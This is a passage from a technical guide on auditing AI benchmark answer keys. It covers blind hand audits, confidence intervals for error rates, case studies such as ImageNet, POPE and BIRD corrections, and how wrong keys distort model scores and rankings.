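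A model from a different developer is only somewhat less likely to share the mistakes of the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that two models from the same developer agreed on their mistakes 2.2 percentage points more often on MMLU than two otherwise similar models from different developers. On a second collection of questions, the difference was 6.6 points, and a shared base architecture added another 7.6. Accuracy mattered more than developer on MMLU: when both models were one standard deviation above average in accuracy, their agreement was about 13.5 points higher. Accurate models are still the better judges because they make fewer mistakes, but they are more likely to share those mistakes with other accurate models.

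The study also used one model's answers in place of the answer keys. This overstated the scores of weaker models, because their answers were marked correct whenever they shared that model's mistakes. The effect was larger for models from the same developer.

*Generalist vs. Specialist Vision Models for Building Attributes* (2026) compared the answers that models from different developers gave about images. When Claude and Gemini agreed on the roof material of buildings in Florida, they were right about 85% of the time, but when they disagreed, Claude was right only 40% of the time. For roof shape in another dataset, the figures were 71% and 16%. Disagreement is thus a good reason to have a person check an item, but the models were wrong too often when they agreed to justify skipping the check.

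The same study let ten models vote, and the vote did worse than Claude alone in all eleven comparisons. Five of the ten votes came from related Gemma models, so one family's mistakes could outweigh the correct answers of a stronger model. A developer using several models from one family could give the family a single vote.

Running one model several times helps even less. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight answers to each medical text question, apparently from repeated runs of one model, and all eight were often the same. According to the answer key, 13.4% to 22.3% of these unanimous answers were wrong on three benchmarks, and 79.0% were wrong on a much harder fourth benchmark.

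Telling the model to argue against its own answer changed none of 746 unanimous answers. When given documents with evidence against its answer, the model changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers but only 3.3% to 5.5% of the correct ones. For a question about an image, an enlarged crop or the output of a text-reading tool might provide such evidence, although the experiment used only text.

Changing the judge's task can also help. *Describe, Don't Decide* (2026) gave eight multimodal models 670 questions comparing two things in an image. When asked directly whether the two were the same, five models leaned towards "different" and three towards "same". When the models described each thing separately, their descriptions gave the right result for 66.3% of the 1,679 comparisons they had got wrong when asked directly. On average, two models' direct answers agreed on 66.6% of the questions, while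 the results from their descriptions agreed on 90.8%. In this case, agreement and accuracy rose together because the descriptions removed a bias that differed from model to model.

The judge should also come from a different developer than the generator. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 published findings on 20 newer models. Most had weakened or disappeared, but judges' preference for their own output had grown stronger. VisionFoundry used Google models both to make the pictures and to check them. If both models confuse left and right in the same pictures, the judge will approve the items that need correcting.

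## Auditing by hand and correcting a released benchmark

Model-made flags can suggest where to look, but a person has to examine the images to find out how many answer keys are wrong. A hand audit does this in seven steps:

1. Write down what counts as an error.
2. Draw a random sample of items.
3. Have two people answer each item without seeing the key or each other's answers.
4. Compare both answers with the key.
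5. Have a third person settle the disagreements.
6. Calculate the error rate and its confidence interval.
7. Decide whether to release, correct or discard the dataset, using a rule chosen before the audit.

### Writing down what counts as an error

Two audits of the same benchmark can reach very different results if they don't share a definition of an error. BIRD is a text benchmark of questions about databases. People wrote both the questions and the answer keys, which are queries in SQL, a language for retrieving data. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier audits of BIRD's 1,534 development questions. One audit reported 106 errors (6.9%) and another reported 768 (50.1%). Most of that gap probably comes from differences in what the auditors counted as an error and how they looked for errors.

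Auditors can disagree just as much about visual questions. For the photograph of four seated people and a waiter, one auditor may accept the key "four" while another calls it wrong. The definition should therefore specify whether auditors count ambiguous items separately from wrong keys, and how they treat images too blurred to settle the question.

The error rate also depends on whether sentences or whole captions are counted. For *VidOmni-Bench*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) had people check captions that five VLMs had written for 500 videos. In the captions by Gemini 3 Flash, an average of 24.1% of the sentences were wrong, but 91.1% of the captions contained at least one wrong sentence. Either figure could appear in a summary as "the error rate".

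Five people judged each sentence as correct, incorrect or unknown, and the majority decided. Kim and colleagues then left out the unknown cases, which makes sense for a test set but can hide errors in an audit. If auditors check 100 items, find 5 wrong answer keys and can't decide on another 10, leaving out the undecided items gives an error rate of 5 in 90, or 5.6%. The true share in the sample could be anywhere from 5% to 15%. Publishing the counts of correct, incorrect and undecided items is safer.

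### Answering before seeing the key

A reviewer who is asked whether the key "four" is correct for the photograph of the five-legged chair may find four legs and stop looking. Approving the answer is also less work than objecting to it. A reviewer who is asked how many legs the chair has must count them.

The people who first labelled ImageNet saw each photograph with a proposed label and had to confirm or reject it, which made it easy to accept a wrong label. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, later found that about 12% of the labels in the validation set were wrong. The original workers also had very little training, so not all of these errors can be blamed on the proposed labels.

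*EGOMEMREASON* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of review. The benchmark has 500 multiple-choice questions about week-long recordings from wearable cameras. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions from descriptions of the recordings. Six annotators then spent about 20 minutes on each question that passed the automatic filters. They saw selected clips and the answer options, with the model's answer highlighted, and could accept, revise or reject the question.

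The researchers then went through the person's whole recording and answered each question that had passed this review, without consulting the proposed key. If their answer differed from the key, they examined the case and revised or rejected the question. With the whole recording, they also found errors that they could not have found from the clips alone. For example, the clips might show someone eating noodles at the kitchen table on Thursday, while a supposedly wrong option, "dumplings", is also correct because the person ate dumplings there on Tuesday.

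Only about 15% of the original questions passed the automatic filters and the human checks. The filters also removed questions that models could answer without the video, so the other 85% can't be taken as the share with wrong answer keys.

With two blind answers per item, the comparison with the key has four possible outcomes:

| Blind answers | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Both match the key | The key is correct | Accept the item |
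| Both give the same other answer | The key is wrong | Send to the third person |
| They differ from each other | The item is ambiguous or difficult | Send to the third person |
| At least one person can't tell | The image may not settle the question | Send to the third person |

The third person should see the image and the candidate answers in random order, without knowing which one is the key. For specialist subjects, this person has to be an expert. One ImageNet photograph labeled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, an American snake that looks almost the same. Two amateurs could easily agree on the wrong species, and the table would then count the key as correct. Volkov and colleagues identified the snake by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

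Captions are harder to audit blind because the auditor has to read the text. The auditor can turn some of the claims into questions, as HalluciDoctor does, but a question can reveal the claim. "What colour is the dog?" implies that there is a dog, so "Which animals are in the picture?" is a better test for an invented dog.

### How many items to check

If auditors find 5 wrong keys in a random sample of 100, the best estimate of the error rate is 5%, but another sample might easily have contained 2 or 9. The Wilson formula turns such a count into a confidence interval. For an observed rate p in a sample of n items, the 95% limits are

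(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

| Wrong keys found | Items checked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2% to 40% |
| 5 | 100 | 2% to 11% |
| 20 | 400 | 3% to 8% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 4% to 7% |

Checking four times as many items roughly halves the width of the interval. The formula assumes that the dataset is much larger than the sample, so if auditors check 400 of 500 items, the interval is much wider than it needs to be.

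A developer who finds no errors in a random sample of 100 items can say only that the dataset's error rate is probably below about 3%. If 3% of the keys were wrong, a sample of that size would still contain no wrong keys about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048).

A developer might decide to release a benchmark if the whole interval is below 5%, check every item if it is all above 5%, and otherwise enlarge the sample. Under this rule, five errors in 100 items would require a larger sample, and so would 20 in 400. By then, two people who each spent five minutes on every item would have worked a total of about 67 hours. At 20 minutes per question, as in EgoMemReason, the total would be about 267 hours. A developer with a small benchmark may do better to check all of it.

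The average in the first row of the table can hide differences between tasks. A sample of 100 items spread over ten tasks has only ten items per task, too few to show whether counting questions have more errors than colour questions. Errors also come in groups. If a generator misreads one image and writes five questions about it, all five answer keys may be wrong. A hundred questions about 20 images therefore give less information about the error rate than a hundred questions about 100 images, and the Wilson interval will be too narrow unless the auditors account for this grouping.

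The sample also has to be random. For SALUS, Zhou and colleagues drew 200 of BIRD's development questions at random and confirmed that the sample had a similar mix of difficulties and databases to the full set. They found errors in 68 of the 200, or 34%, with a Wilson interval of about 28% to 41%. They then added questions whose keys the maintainers had changed, for a total of 298 questions, 166 of them faulty. That larger set is useful for testing software that detects errors, but its error rate of 56% can't be used to estimate the rate in BIRD as a whole.

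### Combining flagged and unflagged items

An auditor can save time by using flags from models, as long as the audit includes some of the items that the models did not flag. Suppose models flag 150 of 1,000 items and people confirm that 60% of these have wrong keys. People also check a random sample of the other 850 and find that 2% are wrong. The estimated error rate for the whole benchmark is

(150 × 0.60 + 850 × 0.02) / 1,000 = (90 + 17) / 1,000 = 10.7%

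An auditor who checked only the flagged items would report 9.0% and miss about 17 wrong keys. The estimate for the unflagged items is also less certain than the one for the flagged items. If the 2% came from 4 errors in a sample of 200, its Wilson interval runs from about 0.8% to 5%, so the 850 unflagged items could contain 7 to 43 wrong keys. That would put the rate for the whole benchmark between about 9.7% and 13.3%.

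In practice, flags can miss far more than this. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (Moore and Diana, 2026), a review of research on exam questions, describes an example from clinical pharmacology in which researchers flagged a question when two models gave the same answer and that answer differed from the key. The published percentages fit a set of 87 questions with 17 faulty ones, of which the models caught only 6. Zhou and colleagues' software did much better on their random sample of BIRD. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged 77 questions, of which 62 were faulty, and missed 6 faulty ones among the other 123. Both results are for text, and models may well miss more when they also have to read an image.

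### What it took to relabel ImageNet

Volkov and colleagues created ReImageNet, one of the two relabellings that Guo used. Its error rate doesn't apply to data written by VLMs, but the difficulties of correcting the labels probably do.

Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators on classes that are easy to confuse and reviewed their work until it was good enough. Each annotator then received a group of related classes, with a median of seven per group, so that nobody had to keep all 1,000 in mind. Before labelling, annotators looked through the photographs and wrote a definition of each class, because some names did not fit the pictures. The class officially named "ear, spike, capitulum", for example, should contain spikes of grain but mostly shows corn. The researchers occasionally gave several annotators the same images, without telling them, to compare their labels.

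The team had expected to write reliable guidelines in advance, based on earlier studies of ImageNet's faults. But the annotators kept finding cases that the guidelines did not cover, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun or whether a face in a mirror counts as a face. At first, the annotators had to label every object they could find. Some objects were only a few dozen pixels wide and recognisable only from their surroundings, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked. The team then limited the rule to objects that stand out at first sight. Labels made before such changes still follow the old rules, so the annotators are now going through the dataset again.

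The 12% of labels that were wrong include those on the 3.8% of photographs that show none of the 1,000 classes. The error rate depends on the counting rules, and Guo calculated 11.1% from the same project's labels. More than one label is correct for 33.3% of the photographs.

The annotators could see labels suggested by models, which helped them notice objects they might have missed. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that the suggestions may also have influenced the annotators' labels. For a benchmark written by a VLM, suggestions from the generator would be especially risky because they could repeat the error that the annotator is supposed to find. An auditor can avoid this by recording the annotators' answers before showing them any suggestions, and then using suggestions from a different model.

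In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, an earlier stage of the project, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) measured how much such suggestions can add. They selected difficult photographs for which the annotators had rejected ImageNet's label and GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators. In a second round, annotators saw four candidate answers in random order, without knowing the source of each: the original label, the new label, GPT-4o's answer and another model's answer.

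In about half of these cases, the annotators accepted GPT-4o's answer as the only correct one or added it to the existing labels (52.6% for photographs with one new label and 49.5% for those with several). For 50.6% of the photographs with one new label, the second round found that label completely wrong. These are some of the hardest images in ImageNet, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary ones. But they show that even trained annotators need a second check, and that a developer who accepted every GPT-4o answer would have added many new errors.

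### Errors that survive an official update

BIRD's maintainers released a corrected version in November 2025, drawing on a year of user reports and a review by five doctoral students and industry engineers. Zhou and colleagues compared this version with their own audit and found that 47 (69%) of the 68 faulty questions in their random sample had not changed at all.

The maintainers may have considered some of these questions acceptable. In Zhou and colleagues' audit, two doctoral students judged each of the 298 questions independently and agreed on 86.24% of them. Two professors decided the rest. The students had to see the answer key to judge whether it was correct, so an audit of this kind may miss errors. Some cases depend on interpretation. One question asks which school district has the highest average reading score, which could mean the average at a single school or across the district.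 But most are plain mistakes. Across all 298 questions, 134 of the 166 errors were queries that did not answer the question, such as one that returned a single account when several fitted the description.

User reports probably favour errors that are easy to notice. A user who loses a point on a question about the colour of a bus may look at the photograph and complain, but few people will recount the jars on a crowded shelf. Maintainers who fix only the reported items can't tell how many errors remain unless they check a new random sample from the corrected version.

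### Deleting, relabelling or accepting several answers

Once auditors have confirmed an error, the maintainers can delete the item, replace its key or accept more than one answer. Each choice changes the scores differently. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, of which 100 have wrong keys. A model correctly answers 720 of the 900 items with correct keys. On the other 100, it gives the correct answer 60 times, matches the wrong key 15 times and gives some other answer 25 times.

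| Treatment of the 100 items | Score |
|---|---|
| Keep the wrong keys | 735 of 1,000 (73.5%) |
| Delete the items | 720 of 900 (80.0%) |
| Replace the keys | 780 of 1,000 (78.0%) |
| Accept the old and the new answer | 795 of 1,000 (79.5%) |

The same model scores 4.5 to 6.5 points higher on the corrected benchmark. Anyone who compares a new model's score on the corrected version with an older model's score on the original could mistake this increase for progress. The ranking of models can also change, as it did when RePOPE corrected the labels in POPE.

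Deleting faulty items is the quickest remedy, and the safest when nobody can establish the right answer. But it changes what the benchmark measures if the errors are concentrated in one kind of question. For example, deleting mostly counting questions makes the score depend less on counting. Volkov and colleagues preferred renaming a class to discarding its photographs.

If the maintainers replace only the answer key, they keep the question and can rescore any stored model answers without running the models again. For a multiple-choice item, this works only if the correct answer is among the options. Otherwise they have to change the options, and they can't reuse the stored answers because the models answered a different question.

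Accepting several answers is right when an item has several defensible ones, such as a photograph of both a mouse and a keyboard, but not when the original label is plainly wrong, because models would still earn points for giving it. Accepting more answers also makes the test easier. On the 48,114 ImageNet photographs with at least one valid label, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 72.5% with the original labels to 77.6% with the new ones, while EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet, went from 91.3% to 91.4%. Any increase comes partly from corrected labels and partly from the larger number of accepted answers, so the new scores are not comparable with the old.

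Volkov and colleagues return to one answer per image by cropping each photograph to a part that contains exactly one labelled object, which gave them 38,628 crops. EVA-02 scored 77.8% on these, well below its score on whole photographs. The crops remove the ambiguity, but they are a different test, so scores on them can't be compared with the old scores either.

### Repairs that introduce new flaws

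Rewriting a faulty question can create another fault. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, tested this on TruthfulQA, a text benchmark about common misconceptions. Language models first checked the multiple-choice questions against 19 rules for writing exam questions, such as having only one correct answer and avoiding vague wording. Three other models then received each question with a list of its flaws and had to correct them:

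| Model that rewrote the questions | Two or more flaws before | Two or more flaws after | No flaws after | At least one new flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 64% | 26% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet | 97% | 64% | 32% | 68% |
| Qwen 235B | 97% | 68% | 26% | 62% |

More than half of the rewritten questions had a flaw that the original did not. Many of the 19 rules are about style, so a flawed question does not necessarily have a wrong answer key. Models also checked the questions, and they agreed only moderately with people. An inconsistent checker may report a new flaw in wording that it accepted in the original, so the figures in the last column are probably too high.

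A revision can also achieve its aim but introduce new errors. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with additional wrong options written by language models. Average accuracy over ten models fell from 79% on MMLU to 63% on MMLU-Pro. But according to the same automatic checks, the share of questions in which a supposedly wrong option was correct rose from 10% to 22%. For example, the answer key for a question about how much an element's atomic number changes is "zero", but a model added "does not change" as a wrong option. Some of the added difficulty is therefore spurious, as it was for AutoConverter's questions.

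A fluent rewrite may also test something different from the original question. Moore and Diana describe an experiment in which GPT-4o revised 20 economics questions. Reviewers found 17 of the revised questions free of flaws, but only 14 still tested the intended content. Similarly, a model correcting an image benchmark could replace "How many jars are on the shelf?" with "What is on the shelf?" because the new question has a clearer answer. The answer key may now be correct, but the question no longer tests counting.

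Reviewers who know which version of a question is the repaired one may judge it too kindly. In another study that Moore and Diana review, four of the study's authors preferred the revised questions, while ten outside evaluators saw no significant overall difference between the revised and original ones. The four authors' closeness to the work may not be the only reason, because they had also agreed on how to apply the rating scale. Moore and Diana recommend keeping both versions and asking reviewers to judge them without knowing which is which. For a visual benchmark, the reviewers should also answer the revised question from the image, because a revised item needs the same blind check as a new one.

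### Checking the audit itself

A fault in the software used for an audit can produce results that look normal. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) recorded the faults in their own audit of five text benchmarks about safety and bias. They changed the questions in controlled ways and checked whether two small models' scores changed as they should.

One of the changes relabeled the answer options. For two benchmarks, the scoring program ignored the new labels, so every "changed" question was identical to the original. The scores therefore stayed the same, which a reader could have mistaken for evidence that the benchmarks were robust. In another test, a program could read only 44% of a model's answers and marked the rest wrong.

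A repair introduced a third fault. The new scoring program searched for two words among the model's 50 most likely next words. On most questions neither word was there, so the program chose the same default answer each time. Li and colleagues noticed this only when they inspected the stored probabilities. Their account covers a single project, so it doesn't show how common such faults are.

A hand audit of images needs less software, but it can fail in similar ways. If the list of images is shifted one row from the questions, people will answer every question from the wrong picture, and most of the answer keys will seem wrong. A program that treats "5" and "five" as different answers will also report false errors. An auditor can test for these failures by adding some items with keys known to be correct and some with deliberately wrong keys. If the auditors miss 4 of 20 planted errors, they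 are probably missing real ones too, perhaps at a higher rate, since planted errors tend to be easier to spot.

### Publishing the corrections

Li and colleagues recommend publishing a log of the faults found in an audit. Each entry should describe the fault, how and when someone found it, which results it affected, and what a reader would have seen in the published figures. It should also record whether the fault was there from the start or came from a repair, how the team fixed it and tested the fix, how much the results changed, and whether any problem remains.

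A log of corrected items can follow the same pattern. For the chair, it would give the item number, the old key "four", the new key "five", the reason for the change and the version in which it took effect. Items that the auditors considered but left alone are worth recording too, so that the next person to report one can see why it wasn't changed. Volkov and colleagues have published their labels and class definitions with a tool that lets anyone suggest corrections.

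Each corrected release needs its own version number, and the old release should remain available so that others can reproduce earlier results. For at least one release, maintainers should publish the same models' scores on both versions so that readers can separate the effect of the corrections from differences between models. If the models' stored answers are still usable, maintainers only need to rescore them.

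Corrections also need to be made in datasets copied from the benchmark. Some datasets, including ImageNet-C, which adds noise and blur, reuse ImageNet's photographs with the original labels, so any errors in those labels remain until someone updates them. The same applies to the five-language benchmarks that Baiamonte and colleagues translated from English. If every item keeps its original number in the copy, the maintainers can apply the published log automatically and check by hand only the items whose wording or image has changed.

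## Reading scores and rankings when some answers are wrong

Suppose auditors estimate that 10% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, but nobody has corrected them. The published scores then reflect both how often a model is right and how often it gives the same wrong answer as the key.

### What a score contains

Let e be the share of items with a wrong key, a the model's accuracy on the sound items, and m the chance that it gives the wrong key's answer on the rest. The measured score S is

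S = (1 − e)a + em

The first term is the points a model earns on sound items, and the second is those it earns by matching wrong keys. For the model that correctly answered 720 of 900 sound items and matched 15 of 100 wrong keys, S is 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.15, or 73.5%.

A perfect model has an a of 1 and an m of 0, so it scores 1 − e, or 90% when 10% of the keys are wrong. A model that scores 93% on the same benchmark must match at least 30% of the wrong keys to get the other three points, even if it answers every sound item correctly. It may have memorised the keys, or it may make the same mistakes as the generator.

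Once auditors have found the wrong keys, they can calculate m for each model by counting how often its stored answers match those keys. The formula fits ambiguous items less well, because a model that matches the key may have given a defensible answer.

### How a less accurate model can come out ahead

Suppose a fraction e of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, and a model's answers match those wrong keys at rate m. If m is the same for all models, the wrong keys change the scores but not the ranking. The gap between two models' scores shrinks to 1 − e times the gap in their accuracy on items with correct keys. The ranking can change only if some models match the wrong keys more often than others.

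Suppose a benchmark has four options per question and the answer key is wrong for 10% of questions. Model A answers 90% of questions correctly, whether or not the key is right, and spreads its mistakes evenly over the three wrong options. It therefore has a 0.10 / 3, or about 3.3%, chance of matching a wrong key. Model B answers 86% of the questions with correct keys correctly, but it makes many of the same mistakes as the generator, so it matches 60% of the wrong keys.

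| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on sound items (a) | 90% | 86% |
| Wrong keys matched (m) | 3.3% | 60% |
| Points from sound items | 81.0 | 77.4 |
| Points from wrong keys | 0.3 | 6.0 |
| Measured score | 81.3% | 83.4% |
| True accuracy | 90% | at most 81.4% |

Model B can be right on at most 40% of the items with wrong keys, which adds at most 4 points to its 77.4 and brings its accuracy to no more than 81.4%. Its benchmark score is 2.1 points higher than the other model's, although it is at least 8.6 points less accurate.

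In general, the measured score of model B is higher than that of model A when

e × (mB − mA) > (1 − e) × (aA − aB)

where the capital letters name the models. In the example, the left side is 0.057 and the right side is 0.036. If A is also the more accurate model overall, the ranking is reversed. Because the two values of m can't differ by more than 1, wrong keys can hide only a limited gap in accuracy on sound items:

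| Wrong keys (e) | Score of a perfect model | Gap they can hide if m differs by 0.3 | Largest gap they can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 0.3 points | 1.0 points |
| 5% | 95% | 1.6 points | 5.3 points |
| 10% | 90% | 3.3 points | 11.1 points |
| 20% | 80% | 7.5 points | 25.0 points |

A lead of 15 points is therefore safe on a benchmark with 5% wrong keys, but a lead of one point may not be.

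When the answer key is wrong, a model's mistake is more likely to earn a point on a yes-or-no question than on a question with four options. If the key is "yes" but the correct answer is "no", any model that gets the question wrong will answer "yes" and earn the point.

### The wrong "yes" keys in POPE

POPE is a set of yes-or-no questions about whether particular objects appear in 500 photographs from COCO. Half of the answer keys are "yes". Its three versions share the same "yes" questions but choose the absent objects differently: at random, from the most common objects, or from those that often appear with the objects in the picture. The keys come from COCO's human annotations, so people made the errors in them, not a VLM.

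For *RePOPE*, published in April 2025, two people looked at all 500 photographs again and agreed on "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for each question:

| Original key | Correct | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| No (average of three versions) | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

COCO's annotators labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli, and they missed people in the background or behind glass. Other cases were ambiguous, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. RePOPE corrects the wrong answer keys and leaves out the ambiguous questions.

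Far more "yes" keys than "no" keys were wrong, so the original labels favoured models that readily answer "yes". The effect is clearest in F1, POPE's main score. F1 combines precision (here, the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of the objects present to which it answers "yes"):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

These are the averages over the three versions for five of the 17 models:

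| Model | "Yes" answers on POPE | F1 on POPE | F1 on RePOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1% (1st) | 91.3% (10th) |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.8% | 89.7% (4th) | 91.1% (12th) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9% (3rd) | 94.2% (1st) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7% (12th) | 94.1% (2nd) |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4% (14th) | 92.9% (4th) |

The published counts also give a rough value for m. On the questions where the labeled answer "yes" was wrong or ambiguous, InternVL2.5-26B answered "yes" about 74% of the time and InternVL2.5-78B about 46%. Many of the larger model's correct or defensible "no" answers therefore counted as missed objects under the original labels.

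Wrong answer keys also made POPE undercount hallucinations. In the version with random objects, InternVL2.5-26B wrongly answered "yes" 60 times according to the old labels and 111 times according to the new ones. The number of wrong "yes" answers nearly doubled for most of the models.

The changes in rank look larger than the changes in score. The top twelve models on POPE were within 1.4 points of each other, so a small correction could move a model many places. Some of the movement also comes from leaving out ambiguous questions rather than from correcting the answer key. Rankings by precision alone or by recall alone stayed roughly the same.

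A VLM would make different errors from COCO's annotators. But if it tends to invent objects, its wrong answer keys will also be mostly "yes", and models that readily answer "yes" will again benefit.

### Why some kinds of model gain more from corrections

In March 2026, Kisel and colleagues compared 13 models on the original and corrected labels of 31,250 ImageNet photographs from 625 classes. The corrections raised the accuracy of VLMs by 6.0 to 10.8 percentage points but hardly affected classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels:

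| Model | Kind | Original labels | Corrected labels | Change in points | Wrong labels matched (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | VLM | 37.1% | 47.9% | +10.8 | 14% |
| Qwen3-VL | VLM | 68.7% | 76.7% | +7.9 | 30% |
| GPT-4o | VLM | 76.4% | 82.4% | +6.0 | 38% |
| SigLIP 2 (giant) | Matches images to text | 84.1% | 87.1% | +3.0 | 48% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Classifier | 88.2% | 88.9% | +0.7 | 58% |
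| EVA-02 | Classifier | 90.1% | 90.0% | −0.1 | 61% |

The last column is calculated from the share of photographs each model got right under both sets of labels. EVA-02 got 90.13% of the photographs right under the original labels and 84.37% right under both. On the remaining 5.76%, it matched an original label that the annotators later rejected. Excluding photographs that show none of ImageNet's classes, 9.51% of the photographs had such a label, so m is 5.76 / 9.51, or about 61%.

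The 60% for model B in the invented example is therefore realistic, at least for a model trained on labels with the same kinds of error. On a generated benchmark, the model that produced the answer key is the most likely to match so many of its wrong answers.

Part of the gain comes from accepting several labels for one photograph, as with the scores on the full ReImageNet set. The March scoring also counted every answer as correct on the 4.3% of photographs that show none of the classes. Volkov and colleagues left such photographs out when they tested newer models on all 1,000 classes. The VLMs still gained 5.1 to 6.1 points and the classifiers at most 1.2, so the VLMs' larger gain does not depend on that scoring choice.

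In the March comparison, the corrections reduced EVA-02's lead over GPT-4o from 13.7 points to 7.7, which matters to anyone deciding whether a general VLM can replace a specialised classifier. The ranking changed very little, as the top two models and the bottom six kept their places and the others moved by at most two places.

EVA-02 stayed ahead because the condition for a reversal was not met. Its m was 0.23 higher than GPT-4o's, which can hide a gap of about 2.4 points when 9.5% of labels are wrong. But on photographs with one correct label that matched the original, EVA-02 was right 96% of the time and GPT-4o 86%. Rankings on ImageNet-Hard also changed little when Guo corrected its ImageNet half, and none of the top ten models moved more than two places.

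### Two benchmarks where the leader changed

LVBench is a set of multiple-choice questions about long videos. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, had 34 annotators recheck all 1,549 questions. Before seeing the existing answer key, each annotator wrote an answer and noted where in the video the evidence was. They found 19 questions unanswerable and changed the answer key for 313 of the other 1,530 (20.5%).

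| System | Original keys | Corrected keys |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, answering directly | 84.1% | 84.9% |
| Gaia, a system that searches the video in several steps | 82.2% | 86.3% |

Piercy and colleagues' own system, Gaia, moved from 1.9 points behind to 1.4 points ahead. They present the results mainly as a measure of answer-key quality, not as evidence about which system is better.

If all 313 changed keys (20.5%) had been wrong, the formula would give a perfect system a score of 79.5% on the original version, but both systems scored higher. They may have matched some wrong keys, but many of the changed keys were probably not wrong. The annotators chose a different existing option in only 94 cases. In the other 219, they rewrote the text of the correct answer, and a model could often have recognised the old wording as the best option. With only 94 wrong keys, e would be 6.1% and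 the highest honest score 93.9%. Some of the 219 must also have been plain errors, so e is probably between 6.1% and 20.5%.

Rankings changed more in a study of BIRD, the text benchmark of human-written database questions. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) corrected 48 of 100 randomly chosen questions and ran 16 systems on both versions. Systems moved five places on average. The first-place system fell to seventh and the second-place system to eleventh, while CHESS rose from seventh to joint first as its score went from 62% to 81%.

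One system, SFT CodeS-15B, dropped from 56% to 52%. On two questions, it had earned points from wrong keys by making the same mistake as the annotators, who forgot to exclude duplicates from a count. It lost those points when the keys were corrected.

The size of the changes in BIRD has other causes too. The researchers also rewrote 19 questions and corrected the background information for 17, so the systems received clearer questions as well as a better answer key. With only 100 questions, each answer is worth one percentage point, and a score of 70% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so some systems could have changed places by chance.

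Wrong keys can also distort measures of confidence. If a model is 95% sure that the chair has five legs, but the key is wrongly "four", the benchmark counts the answer as a confident mistake. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam, measured calibration error, the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. On the revised questions, it fell from 63 to 28 for GPT-5.2 and from 70 to 28 for DeepSeek-V3.2. All the models also scored higher on these questions. Much of their apparent overconfidence therefore came from faulty questions and keys.

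### Correct answers that the scoring program rejects

The formula can also account for overly strict scoring. If a scoring program accepts only a share q of the correct answers to sound items, the score is

S = (1 − e)aq + em

with m now counting only matches that the program accepts. In July 2026, Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?*, examined how many acceptable answers such programs reject.

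They tested six VLMs on six benchmarks and had a text model, DeepSeek-Chat, compare about 37,000 rejected answers with the keys. People then reviewed a sample of 570 rejected answers. Of those that DeepSeek-Chat had called acceptable, the reviewers agreed on 97.6%. For the four models that ran on the full benchmarks, accepting these answers raised the scores as follows:

| Benchmark | Increase in points | Apparent errors that were acceptable |
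|---|---|---|
| ST-VQA, text in photographs | 7.5 to 10.8 | 28% to 48% |
| TextVQA, text in photographs | 3.4 to 6.1 | 21% to 32% |
| DocVQA, scanned documents | 1.4 to 2.9 | 19% to 46% |
| ChartQA, machine-generated part | 0.0 to 0.5 | 0% to 4% |

The difference between the benchmarks comes mostly from the kind of answer. In the machine-generated part of ChartQA, 86% of the answers are numbers, dates or a simple yes or no, which can be worded in only a few ways. Developers can score such questions with a simple program, but for questions about what a sign says, the program should accept several forms of the answer.

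On ST-VQA, 47.7% of InternVL3's apparent errors were acceptable answers. A developer who reviews the apparent errors to find the model's visual weaknesses would therefore spend almost half the time on answers that need no improvement.

The loss differed between models. Dividing the official scores on ST-VQA by the corrected ones gives a q of about 92% for InternVL3 and 87% for Gemma 3. Even so, the only changes in the order of the four models were one swap between neighbours on TextVQA and one on DocVQA. *KnowVis* (2026), which tests image generators, reports a similar result. After people corrected a judge's errors for five models, no model moved by more than one place.

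Ye and colleagues tested a simple remedy for strict scoring, a program that removed extra words from the answers and accepted more spellings of the answer keys. It raised the official scores by 1.34 points on average. They did not measure how often the answer keys were wrong, because DeepSeek-Chat never received the images.

The wording of the instructions also affects scores. Ye and colleagues reworded them in seven harmless ways, such as asking for "a short exact response". On InfographicVQA, a set of questions about infographics, the rewording changed whether Gemma 3's answer counted as correct on 29.4% of the questions on average, and lowered its official score by 14.8 points. On the machine-generated part of ChartQA, it changed InternVL3's results on only 1.8% of the questions.

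### Repeatable scores and correct scores

Running a benchmark twice is an easy way to test it, but it can't reveal wrong keys, because they are just as wrong the second time. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Measurers*, therefore tested hallucination benchmarks in four ways. Their framework, HQM, borrows its measures from psychological testing:

- **Repeated test.** Run the same questions again with a different random seed and correlate the models' two sets of scores.
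- **Reworded test.** Do the same with a reworded version of the questions.
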